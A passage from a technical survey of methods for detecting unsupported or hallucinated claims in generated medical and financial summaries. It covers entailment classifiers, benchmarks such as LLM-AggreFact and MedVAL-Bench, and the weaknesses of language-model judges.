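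Adding the triplets changed 113 of the Qwen judge's verdicts, correcting 20 and making 93 wrong. The most common problem was timing, such as a figure attached to the wrong period. When a triplet contradicted the page it came from, the judges also tended to follow the triplet. The vector method had the lowest score of the four with the page alone, but it lost only about 9% of that score when the triplets were added and then scored highest.

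F1 reflects little of the decline in performance. The Qwen judge's F1 fell only from 0.863 to 0.818, but a program that called every answer grounded would score 0.81, because 68% of the answers were grounded and F1 here measures how well a detector recognises grounded answers.

The labels make this result harder to interpret. Only one person labelled each answer, and annotators could reject an answer because its triplet had a wrong value, even if the page supported the answer. The benchmark therefore tests the graph as well as the text. Still, the scores of two different judges fell by more than half, which is hard to explain by labelling alone.

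Graphs worked better for finding the right text. *FinReflectKG – MultiHop* (2025), from the same line of research, tested questions that required facts from several places in the filings. Selecting the evidence with a graph raised the correctness of answers by about 24% compared with supplying a window of pages, and used 84.5% fewer tokens. Although the study measured the correctness of answers rather than the detection of unsupported statements, the two results together favour using the graph to find a page and then having the judge read that page.

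### When records change over time

Suppose the toy chart also has an emergency note from 3 March that reads "aspirin 300 mg given". Doctors often give a single large dose when they suspect a heart attack and a smaller daily dose afterwards. A search for "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily" may rank the emergency note first because it contains the same number. A judge given only this note could mark the sentence as supported, although the dose in the discharge line is 75 mg.

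Corrections cause a similar problem, because the old value often stays in the record next to the new one. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests models on business records that change in this way. In one example, a model correctly gave a project's current deadline but repeated it when asked for the previous one, even though the previous date was still in the files.

Judges also miss timing errors in clinical text. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared a language-model judge with human reviewers on timelines generated from 52 clinical notes. The humans found 175 cases in which the timeline tied an older fact to the hospital admission, mostly about drugs the patient was already taking, and the judge missed 169 of them. The total counts were still similar, with 608 timing errors found by the humans and 602 by the judge, because the judge reported more errors of other kinds, many of them about how precise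 a date should be.

The systems in this section handle time very differently. CuraView's graph has no dates on its links, which Ye and colleagues name as a limitation. CuraView's grading function also checks for conflict first, so an outdated line in the record can cause a correct sentence to be graded E4. DOSSIER can express order exactly, as in "at least three low blood pressure readings after the first dose", but it can't detect a correction that a doctor wrote in a note.

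EHR-INSPECTOR labels each item in a note as past, active or planned, and checks only the active ones against the current stay. Without this filter, its precision fell from 72% to 63%. The filter also means that it never checks statements about the patient's history. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes another checker, which compares the order of events in the summary and the record. It also looks for states that can't occur together, such as being on a ventilator and breathing room air unaided. This can reveal a conflict, but it can't show which entry is right.

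Always trusting the newest entry would be dangerous for facts that doctors record once and rarely repeat. The health-coaching system in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) therefore has a language model give less weight to old medication lists but full weight to allergies of any age. This protects a patient whose only allergy entry is ten years old. But it would also preserve the mistaken penicillin allergy from the earlier example, even if a recent test had ruled it out.

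Copied text makes dates even less useful, because a note from yesterday may contain a sentence written years ago. When two entries disagree, a detector can show the doctor both, with their dates and sources, for example "aspirin 300 mg, emergency note, 3 March; aspirin 75 mg once daily, discharge medication".

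## Entailment classifiers and small trained checkers

After a detector finds evidence relevant to a claim, it must decide whether the evidence supports the claim. VeriFact prompts a large language model to make this decision. An entailment classifier is a much smaller model that does the same task without generating text. It takes a passage and a statement together and returns a probability for each of three labels: entailment (supported), contradiction (contradicted) and neutral (not addressed).

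The model first gives each label a raw score: z₁ for entailment, z₂ for neutral and z₃ for contradiction. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose the passage is the discharge line of the toy chart and the statement is "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily." If the raw scores are −1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 3 for contradiction, the probabilities are 2%, 7% and 91%.

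A typical classifier has a few hundred million parameters, so a hospital can run it on an ordinary graphics card. Developers usually train it on pairs of single sentences, like the clinical pairs that Romanov and Shivade collected, but hospital records and generated summaries are much longer.

### From pairs of sentences to a whole summary

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an entailment classifier failing on longer texts. Given a news article and a three-sentence summary, the classifier put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. When the classifier instead compared each summary sentence with each article sentence, the third sentence never scored above 0.04.

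Their method, also called SummaC, combines these small verdicts in two steps. For each summary sentence, it keeps the highest entailment probability that any source sentence gives it. It then averages these maxima over the summary. If Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source passage i entails statement j, and there are N statements, then:

score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

In the news example, the maxima were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Averaging hides errors in longer summaries because one low score has less effect. Nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04 would average 0.89, so a detector should also show each sentence's score.

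For a clinical example, suppose the toy chart also records that the man was taking metformin 1,000 mg twice daily when he arrived. A summary makes three statements, and a classifier returns these entailment probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Line of the chart | "He has high blood pressure." | "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily." | "He left hospital on half his previous metformin dose." |
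|---|---|---|---|
| History: hypertension, type 2 diabetes | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| On arrival: metformin 1,000 mg twice daily | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Discharge medication: aspirin 75 mg once daily, metformin 500 mg twice daily | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| **Highest** | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The summary scores 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5 for each statement, the detector correctly flags the aspirin dose but also flags the metformin statement, which the chart supports. That support comes from two lines together, but the maximum is taken over scores for single lines. Splitting the statement into smaller claims wouldn't help, because it makes only one claim. If the classifier were given both metformin lines as a single passage, it might score the statement 0.93, which would raise the summary's score to 0.64.

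Longer passages solve this problem only when the two lines are close together. In a real chart, weeks of notes may separate the arrival and discharge lists, so the detector would need to search for both lines and put them in one passage.

Taking the maximum also becomes riskier as the record grows, because an extra passage can raise a statement's score but never lower it. If a classifier wrongly marks one in every 1,000 irrelevant passages as support, and these errors are independent, an invented statement checked against 1,000 such passages has a 63% chance of passing. Taking the maximum also ignores contradictions, so the emergency note with the single 300 mg dose would be enough for the wrong aspirin dose to pass, even if the discharge line gives a different dose.

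How finely the source should be split depends on the classifier. Laban and colleagues tested their method on six collections of news summaries. With a classifier trained on one general set of sentence pairs, balanced accuracy was 56.4% when comparing whole texts and 70.3% when comparing individual sentences. After the classifier was trained on a second set as well, both approaches reached 72.1%, and comparing each summary sentence with the whole article did best, at 73.1%. Splitting the summary helped in every comparison, but splitting the source mattered much less with the classifier trained on both sets.

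Another version was trained to use all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It reached 74.4%, but its verdict can no longer be traced to a single source sentence.

AlignScore, a later checker, compares each generated sentence with larger pieces of the source. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, keeps each sentence's score against its best-matching chunk, and averages those scores. Its developers trained it on seven kinds of language task, including question answering and paraphrase. The metformin statement could pass if both lines fell into the same chunk.

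### How MiniCheck learned to combine sentences

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained a small model on statements like the metformin one. They argued that existing checkers overlooked parts of long claims and struggled to combine information from several sentences. Real examples of such errors, with labels, were scarce, so they had language models create them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts.
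2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences and therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. If the remaining information doesn't imply the missing fact, the claim is now unsupported.

For the metformin statement, one sentence would give the dose on arrival and the other the dose at discharge. A reader needs both to tell that the dose was halved.

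The researchers also paired the documents with smaller claims built from some of the facts. The same claim can therefore appear once with a document that supports it and once with a document that doesn't. This forces the model to use the document, because the wording of the claim alone doesn't show whether it is supported.

A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each third of a document. The researchers then remove the document's sentences one at a time and have GPT-4 check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. Together, the two methods produced 14,000 examples. For the best version of MiniCheck, the researchers added 21,000 difficult sentence pairs from an existing collection and trained a model with 770 million parameters. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples.

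In most of the synthetic examples, a claim is unsupported because the document lacks evidence for it, not because the document contradicts it. MiniCheck also returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so it doesn't separate contradicted claims from those the document doesn't address.

To test their model, Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Each item is a document, a claim and a human label. Most of the claims are text that language models generated, with no injected errors. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the datasets:

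| Checker | Average balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SummaC, simple version | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 |
| AlignScore with MiniCheck's 14,000 examples added | 72.7 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 |

The AlignScore comparison is the clearest evidence for the training method, because the underlying model stayed the same. MiniCheck was also much cheaper than GPT-4, costing $0.24 rather than $107 to check the 13,000 test claims. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that verifying an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it.

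Splitting the test claims into atomic facts made little difference to accuracy but required two to four times as many checks. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck lost 1.4. Most claims in the benchmark are single sentences, however, and splitting still helps to show which part of a sentence is wrong.

### LLM-AggreFact in late 2026

The benchmark now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the five leading systems on the benchmark's public leaderboard averaged between 78.5% and 79.5% on 15 November 2026. All five are "decision models", a type that several companies introduced in 2026. These models answer closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text. The top three each have 27 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as MiniCheck.

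The eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, is one of the easier ones, so comparing today's averages with those from 2024 exaggerates the progress. On the original ten datasets, the leader, nimble-v4-max, averages about 78.4%, less than four points above MiniCheck:

| Claims from | MiniCheck, 2024 (%) | nimble-v4-max, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 69.9 | 67.6 |
| Meeting summaries (TofuEval-MeetB) | 77.3 | 82.4 |
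| Wikipedia text with citations (WiCE) | 72.2 | 87.1 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| Average of the original ten | 74.7 | 78.4 |

About two-fifths of the total gain comes from WiCE alone. Scores on ExpertQA have hardly changed, and every leading system is close to 60% there. The lower score on AggreFact-CNN means little because that dataset has only 57 unsupported claims.

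Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, checks each claim with up to three commercial models and combines their answers. It scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.47 to 80.53, so it is tied with the leader. Its largest advantage was on AggreFact-CNN, where it got 15 claims right that one of its component models, used alone, got wrong. Eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time, which supports SummaC's approach.

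Systems with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On a sample of 2,992 claims, one decision model accepted 89.5% of the supported claims but caught only 67.8% of the unsupported ones. A general-purpose frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%, yet its balanced accuracy differed from the decision model's by only one percentage point.

A checker with high balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. On RAGTruth, where about 8% of the claims are unsupported, the combined system had a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. Its rates imply that it flagged about 1,150 claims correctly and 2,280 wrongly, so only about a third of its flags were right.

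The performance of newer small checkers also depends heavily on the model they start from. The checker in *InFi-Check* (2026) averaged 77.5% across six benchmarks when built on a Llama model and 83.7% when built on a Qwen model. These figures are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label), so they aren't comparable with the LLM-AggreFact scores.

### HallDetect: several passage sizes at once

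HallDetect avoids choosing a single passage size. As Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, explain, it treats the source as one passage, then cuts it into 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. A small language model copies out the claims in the generated text, but takes no part in judging them. An entailment classifier with 435 million parameters compares each claim c with every passage k:

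score(c) = maxₖ P(entailment) − maxₖ P(contradiction)

The strongest support and the strongest contradiction for a claim can come from different passages. In the paper's example, a summary says a mayor opposed a transit plan, but according to the source she praised it and a council member voted against it. The strongest support for the claim is 0.18 and the strongest contradiction is 0.86, giving a score of −0.68.

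If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole text. Otherwise, it takes the geometric mean of the scores (the nth root of their product, for n claims) and flags the text if the mean is 0.5 or lower.

This rule works better for contradictions than for inventions. A claim that the source doesn't address has little support and little contradiction, so its score is close to zero and could be positive or negative. Suppose a summary has nine claims that score 0.9 and an invented appendectomy. HallDetect flags the summary if the appendectomy scores −0.05, but at +0.05 the geometric mean is 0.67 and the summary passes.

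As with CuraView, an outdated line in the record can count against a correct statement. For example, "He takes metformin 500 mg twice daily" is correct at discharge, but the record of the patient's dose on arrival seems to contradict it. If the statement scored 0.97 for support and 0.95 for contradiction, its overall score would be only 0.02.

The same classifier found 51.7% of the unfaithful news summaries when it read each article and summary whole. HallDetect found 96 to 100%, depending on which model extracted the claims, but its precision was 58 to 64%, compared with 83% for the classifier reading whole texts. On summaries of dialogues, HallDetect's best precision was 22%, which means more than three false alarms for each real error it found.

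On biomedical questions, HallDetect's F1 ranged from 0.455 to 0.672, while a method that only measured how similar the answer was to the source reached 0.603. Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck or SummaC, the methods most similar to it. They also changed how claims were split at the same time as the passage sizes, so the gain in recall may not come from the passage sizes.

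### From general text to biomedical claims

A classifier that works well on general text can fail completely in a specialised field. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa, an entailment model, on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, a general benchmark of answers, dialogues and summaries. Half of the HaluEval texts are faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half to contain hallucinations. On 4,500 test examples, the detector reached an F1 of 0.915 and an AUROC of 0.977. Averaging the results of 20 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, raised F1 to 0.931.

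The researchers then removed the source text from the test examples and ran the same detector again:

| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The detector clearly needed the source for summaries. Half of the examples are hallucinated, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.67, which makes 0.73 a poor result. For question answering, the detector hardly used the source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that this is because the false answers contain implausible names and numbers. The detector may also have learned how ChatGPT writes when told to hallucinate, which is a benchmark shortcut. Either way, it would be of little use on a medical chart, where a wrong dose can look as plausible as the right one.

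They nevertheless conclude that the detector performs genuine entailment reasoning. The results support that for summaries, but not for question answering.

For the biomedical test, they used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. They compared the HaluEval detector with three models fine-tuned on 484 SciFact examples, including PubMedBERT, whose developers had pre-trained it on biomedical articles:

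| Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval only | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact | 0.604 | 0.488 | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.472 | 0.533 | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.764 | 0.627 | 0.808 |

If 37 of the 106 test claims were contradicted, flagging every claim would give exactly the HaluEval detector's accuracy and F1. Flagging none would then give 65% accuracy, and only PubMedBERT is more accurate than that.

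With so few test claims, the AUROC of 0.808 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.90. PubMedBERT's lead over the HaluEval detector is probably real, but the difference between 0.582 and 0.610 could easily be chance. The training set was also tiny. On HaluEval, a detector trained on 2,100 examples failed almost completely, with an F1 of 0.01, and needed about 5,300 to reach 0.70. More biomedical examples might have helped the general models too.

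The test may overstate PubMedBERT's ability. The model's pre-training data may have included some of the articles behind the claims, and the researchers didn't repeat the test on SciFact with the source removed. They also kept only claims that the evidence supports or contradicts. A source would neither support nor contradict an invented appendectomy, so the results don't show whether PubMedBERT could detect one.

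Chundru and Biswas also used HaluEval to train a small language model to prefer faithful answers. The model's hallucination rate, as measured by their detector, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. The detector was also trained on HaluEval, so the model may partly have learned to write text that the detector accepts.

### Copied text in hospital summaries

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023) compared automatic scores with the judgements of six clinicians. The clinicians checked 29 generated summaries (245 sentences) against the patients' notes. They found mistakes in 18% of the medical details, and the most common type was incorrect information.

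SummaC's scores had a correlation of 0.453 with the clinicians' judgements. The share of a sentence's words that also appeared in the notes did just as well, at 0.457. The model that wrote the summaries copied 95% of its words from the notes, and copied text is usually faithful, though it can still be wrong. One summary copied "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note although the patient was by then gravely ill, and a clinician marked this as a critical error.

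Training the scoring methods on clinical text lowered their average correlation with the clinicians' judgments from 0.501 to 0.468, which seems to conflict with PubMedBERT's success. The effect depended on how much of a sentence was copied. Among the quarter of sentences with the least copied text, clinical training raised one method's correlation from 0.30 to 0.43. This quarter is probably the better guide to summaries by current language models, which rephrase more than the 2023 model did, but the sample is only about 60 sentences.

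The scores also matched the clinicians' judgments best when the methods were given only a few closely related sentences from the notes, whereas VeriFact's large judge did much better with 50 facts than with five. A small classifier therefore depends more than a large judge on a search that returns only closely related text.

### Small gains in clinical studies

Researchers also use entailment scores to judge whether a change to a summarisation system has made it more faithful. In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, then 1,800 more with related research abstracts added to the prompt. Adding the abstracts raised the mean entailment probability by 0.0125 and the share of sentences scoring above 0.5 by 1.3 percentage points.

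Both gains are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but with 1,800 pairs even a tiny difference can be. Readers probably wouldn't notice either gain. Williams also rated 51 outputs by hand, and the ratings for unsupported claims had almost no correlation with the entailment scores (−0.058). One person's ratings of 51 outputs can't rule out a modest relationship, but they give no reason to believe that the 0.0125 gain means fewer unsupported claims.

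Part of the problem may be that Williams gave the classifier the whole trial record as one passage, which worked badly for SummaC's weaker classifier. The mean entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summary, so Williams's classifier found little support even for ordinary sentences.

*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) reports a larger effect. Three language models turned 500 partly synthetic menstrual health records into summaries for patients. A version of PubMedBERT trained on clinical sentence pairs then checked each atomic claim. The average share of unsupported claims was 24.2% with a plain prompt and 18.8% with instructions to stay close to the record. It fell to 17.8% when the models also received plain-language definitions of medical terms. In a summary with 20 claims, the drop from 24.2%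 to 17.8% would mean about one fewer unsupported claim.

The source record given to the classifier had to include the definitions. Without them, the classifier flagged correct explanations, such as what "heart rate variability" means, because the patient's data don't explain the term.

Ayadi and colleagues also ran the classifier in reverse to find omissions, testing whether the summary entails each important field of the patient's record. By this measure, the smallest model, Phi-4-mini, omitted more when it received the instructions and definitions. However, it also tended to explain values instead of repeating them, and the classifier can miss a paraphrased fact, so some of the apparent omissions may be false alarms. No clinician checked any of these scores.

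## Language-model judges trained on deliberately corrupted text

Unlike an entailment classifier, which learns its labels in training, a language-model judge is given its task in written instructions, so a developer can redefine "support" by editing one paragraph of the prompt. However, the judge's verdict can also depend on the prompt's wording and on whatever else the model has learned. Some researchers therefore train judges further on text they have deliberately corrupted.

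### What goes into a judge's prompt

A typical prompt has five parts. For the wrong aspirin dose in the toy summary, they could be:

- Source: the five lines of the chart
- Statement: "He takes aspirin 300 mg once daily."
- Rule: accept the statement only if the chart establishes it; allow synonyms but no outside facts
- Labels: supported, contradicted or not addressed
- Reason: quote the deciding line of the chart, then give the label

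A language-model judge should write its reason before its label. It writes one word after another, so a reason written after the label can't influence the label.

Real prompts differ most in their rules. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judges' bias towards their own text, counts an answer as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if it isn't based on the context when the task requires it to be. Its five labels run from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". A long summary with one wrong dose would probably get "most is faithful", and a doctor couldn't tell from that label what to correct.

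The rule in *RankJudge* (2026) accepts reasonable inferences from several statements. It excludes negative claims unless the source directly contradicts them, on the grounds that absence is hard to verify claim by claim. A judge prompted with this rule would skip "He has never had surgery" in a summary of the toy chart, although a surgeon might rely on that sentence.

For financial summaries, the judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also receives a list of key facts from the source and ten types of error to look for, such as swapped entities and invented causes. It returns a verdict, a severity rating and an explanation for each faulty claim. The researchers run GPT-4.1 twice and flag the summary if either run does. This catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If each run independently flagged 10% of good summaries by mistake, the two together would flag 19%.

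A prompt can also change how readily a judge flags errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), GPT-5 checks the factuality of medical answers without a source. The prompt describes errors as fairly rare and instructs the judge to be very confident before reporting one. In a check for faithfulness to source records, the same wording would probably reduce false alarms but let more wrong doses through.

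### Where judges go wrong

A judge's background knowledge can override the source. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on whether an answer matched a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random wrong answer. Across the judges, the most severe error was rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was an answer the judge already treated as correct, so misunderstood instructions do not explain it.

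Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, and changing the prompt didn't resolve it. But in the same test, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, and the ordinary version from 98.6% to 49.3%. Newer models seem to have largely overcome the problem for short reference answers, but the same may not hold for a long chart.

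Judges can also pass additions that the source doesn't address. In one test, *JuryProbe* (2026) corrupted claims by adding false material on subjects that the reference didn't cover. The judges correctly accepted all 300 clean claims but also accepted 42 of the 300 corrupted ones (14%). A judge that looks only for contradictions will miss such additions, and could pass the invented appendectomy for the same reason.

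The opposite problem is relying too heavily on whatever passage the search returns. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 646 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one with a small factual change, such as a different dose. A strong language model reached a macro-F1 of 91% with the right passage but only about 35% with a wrong one, worse than with no passage. When the system passed cases with doubtful evidence to a person, the score rose from 61% to 74%.

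Leniency towards text from the same model is harder to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured their own text or text from related models. A judge may also favour such text because it is better, so a fair test has to correct for quality. Some studies that did so still found a bias.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference, but it could have missed a small bias because only one model judged its own summaries and there were no human ratings. The differences between judges were much larger. GPT-4o mini rated one Qwen model's summaries 13 to 16 points above the consensus, while GPT-OSS-120B rated the same model 10 to 15 points below it. Using a judge from another developer may reduce self-preference without making the score neutral.

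A judge can give different verdicts under two prompts with the same meaning. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each of two prompts. Its majority choice changed between prompts on two of the ten questions, but that sample is too small to estimate a general rate. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses a larger set of 880 items and scores a judge by how often its verdict stays the same under both wordings. A judge that is always wrong can still score perfectly on this measure. Some of the disagreement between wordings is also noise, since a judge may change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice.

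The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that small changes in wording can alter how strictly a judge marks. One grader used in medical education was lenient until it was explicitly told to be strict. Changing the rule itself can have a larger effect, as it did for the visit notes in *Beyond Literal Summarization*.

### How MedVAL makes its training data

A developer can train the judge on examples of good and bad text instead of rewriting its prompt. Doctors' labels for such examples are expensive, so Aali, Bikia and colleagues at Stanford (2025) had language models create and label the examples. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* describes their method, MedVAL, and appeared in npj Digital Medicine in 2026.

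Physicians on the team defined four levels of risk. Each corresponds to a damage level, δ:

| Risk level | δ | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0 | No expert review needed |
| 2 (low) | 0.33 | Expert review optional |
| 3 (moderate) | 0.67 | Expert review required |
| 4 (high) | 1 | Expert must rewrite the text |

The method then works as follows:

1. A language model, the generator, writes a clean output for a medical input, such as an impression for a set of X-ray findings. If an expert has already written one, the method uses that instead.
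2. The software picks a damage level at random, and the generator writes a second output with errors of that severity. At 0.67, the errors should be ones that could plausibly affect a clinical decision.
3. A second model, the validator, compares both outputs with the input and grades their damage.
4. If the grades are close enough to the intended levels, both outputs enter the training set, with the validator's grades as their labels.
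5. The researchers fine-tune a model on this set.

Let a be the validator's grade for the clean output and b its grade for the corrupted one. The formula for consistency is:

score = 1 − [a² + (b − δ)² + (b − a − δ)²] / 6

The first term is zero if the validator finds no damage in the clean text. The second is zero if it finds the intended damage in the corrupted text. The third compares the gap between the two grades with the intended gap.

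Dividing by 6 keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the worst case, a clean text gets a grade of 1 and a severely damaged text (δ = 1) gets a grade of 0. The three terms are then 1, 1 and (0 − 1 − 1)² = 4, which add up to 6 and give a score of 0.

Suppose the damage level is 0.67, and the validator rates the clean text 0 and the corrupted text 0.33. The terms are 0, 0.1156 and 0.1156, so the score is 1 − 0.2312/6, or about 0.96. The filter keeps pairs that score at least 0.9, so this pair stays in the training set even though the validator rated the corrupted text one risk level too low. If the validator had rated the corrupted text 0, two levels too low, the score would have been 0.85 and the filter would have dropped the pair.

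The one-level difference matters because experts must review a text graded 0.67 but may skip one graded 0.33. The new judge is trained on the validator's grade, so it would learn that review is optional for this text. That may be correct, since the generator sometimes writes milder errors than the prompt requested. The formula can't show whether the generator or the validator was wrong.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o was both the generator and the validator. The filter therefore measured GPT-4o's consistency with itself, and it can pass errors that GPT-4o misjudges the same way both times.

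A judge may also learn to use writing style as a shortcut. Three of the four training tasks had expert-written outputs, so people wrote many of the clean texts, while GPT-4o wrote the corrupted ones. Kwok and colleagues found that a classifier using only surface features was right 80 to 88% of the time on an older medical dataset with human-written truths and model-written errors. On MedFabric, where a model wrote both versions, it was right only 31 to 56% of the time. The cue is weaker in MedVAL's training data because δ can be 0, so some model-written texts count as clean. A model also wrote all the outputs in MedVAL's test, so a judge could not do well there by recognising human prose.

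The filter kept 1,131 of 2,000 training examples, and its benefit varied between models. For Qwen3-4B, training on all the examples raised F1 on the four risk levels from 42.8% to 51.1%, and filtering added only 1.6 points, so most of its improvement came from imitating GPT-4o. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained more from the filter, which raised its F1 from 33.4% to 42.9%. CuraView's judge also improved after training on injected errors.

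### The test on 840 outputs

The test set, *MedVAL-Bench*, contains 840 generated outputs from six tasks:

| Task | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Answering a medication question | 135 |
| Shortening a patient's message to one question | 120 |
| Summarising radiology findings | 190 |
| Rewriting a radiology impression in plain language | 190 |
| Translating a hospital course into Spanish | 120 |
| Turning a consultation into an assessment and plan | 85 |

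The researchers again asked for a random level of damage in each output. Twelve physicians, who did not know about the injected errors, graded the outputs' risk and listed the errors. The researchers then tested ten models and trained five of them with MedVAL. Training raised the five models' average F1 from 66.2% to 82.8% for classifying outputs as safe (levels 1 and 2) or unsafe, and from 36.7% to 51.0% for classifying them into all four risk levels.

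Most of the first gain comes from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 15.3% to 80.9%. Without it, the average would have risen from 78.9% to 83.3%. GPT-4o fell from 85.8% to 84.9%.

The safe/unsafe scores also appear to have a labelling mistake. Aali and colleagues define sensitivity as recall for unsafe outputs and specificity as recall for safe ones, but their accuracy figures fit only if the two are the other way round. Physicians graded 44.4% of the outputs as unsafe. For the trained GPT-4o, the paper reports a sensitivity of 79.2%, a specificity of 90.6% and an accuracy of 84.3%. With the stated definitions, accuracy would be 0.444 × 79.2 + 0.556 × 90.6 = 85.5%. With the labels swapped, it is 84.3%. The other models' figures also fit the swapped labels, which give these results:

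| Model | Unsafe outputs caught, before and after training (%) | Safe outputs passed, before and after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.0 → 56.0 | 8.6 → 91.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1 → 78.6 | 67.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.3 → 75.2 | 85.8 → 83.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.7 → 83.1 | 78.4 → 84.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.1 → 90.6 | 83.5 → 79.2 |

The reported F1 therefore measures how well the models recognise safe text. Training raises the average F1 for unsafe text only from about 71% to 77%. The smallest Llama flagged almost everything before training but missed 44% of the unsafe outputs afterwards, which would be dangerous in a hospital even though its reported F1 was much higher. GPT-4o caught more unsafe outputs after training, although its reported F1 fell slightly. The trained Qwen3-4B, which the team released, missed about a quarter of the unsafe outputs.

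Most models also improved on the three of six test tasks that were not in the training data, although the test errors were produced with the same instructions for corrupting text as the training errors. On MEDEC, a separate benchmark of errors in clinical notes, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%. These gains are smaller but are better evidence that the training carries over to other kinds of error.

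### "Non-inferior to a single expert"

Aali and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was statistically non-inferior to a single human expert. They tested this on 90 outputs, 15 per task, that more than one physician had graded. The majority grade served as the answer key. They repeatedly resampled the outputs and compared GPT-4o's F1 with that of a randomly chosen physician. They declared non-inferiority if the lower confidence limit for the difference in F1 was above −0.05.

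The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4o was more than five points worse than one of these physicians on this kind of sample. It doesn't show that the two were equally good or that their mistakes were equally dangerous. A judge could match a physician's F1 while grading high-risk texts worse, if it graded harmless texts better. The test also didn't cover the smaller models that hospitals could run themselves.

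The answer key also complicates the comparison with GPT-4o, because each physician's own grade counted towards the majority, which favours the physician. But two of the tasks had only two physicians, who can't form a majority when they disagree. The physicians also agreed less on some tasks than on others, which makes a "single expert" a less consistent standard for those tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.848 overall but only 0.560 for the shortened patient messages.

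### Medication questions have no source

For medication questions, the only input is the question. One patient asks when fluorouracil, a drug that targets abnormal skin cells, starts to cause skin redness, and the generated answer is two to four days. The question contains no information about timing, so any answer that gives a time would fail a strict faithfulness test.

Yet the physicians graded 36.3% of the answers to medication questions as level 1. They must have used their medical knowledge, and a judge has to do the same to match their grades. This part of MedVAL-Bench therefore tests factuality. The trained GPT-4o also improved most on this part, from an F1 of 59.8% to 69.5% on the four risk levels, so some of its overall gain did not come from better comparison of a text with its record.

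### Grading by risk of harm

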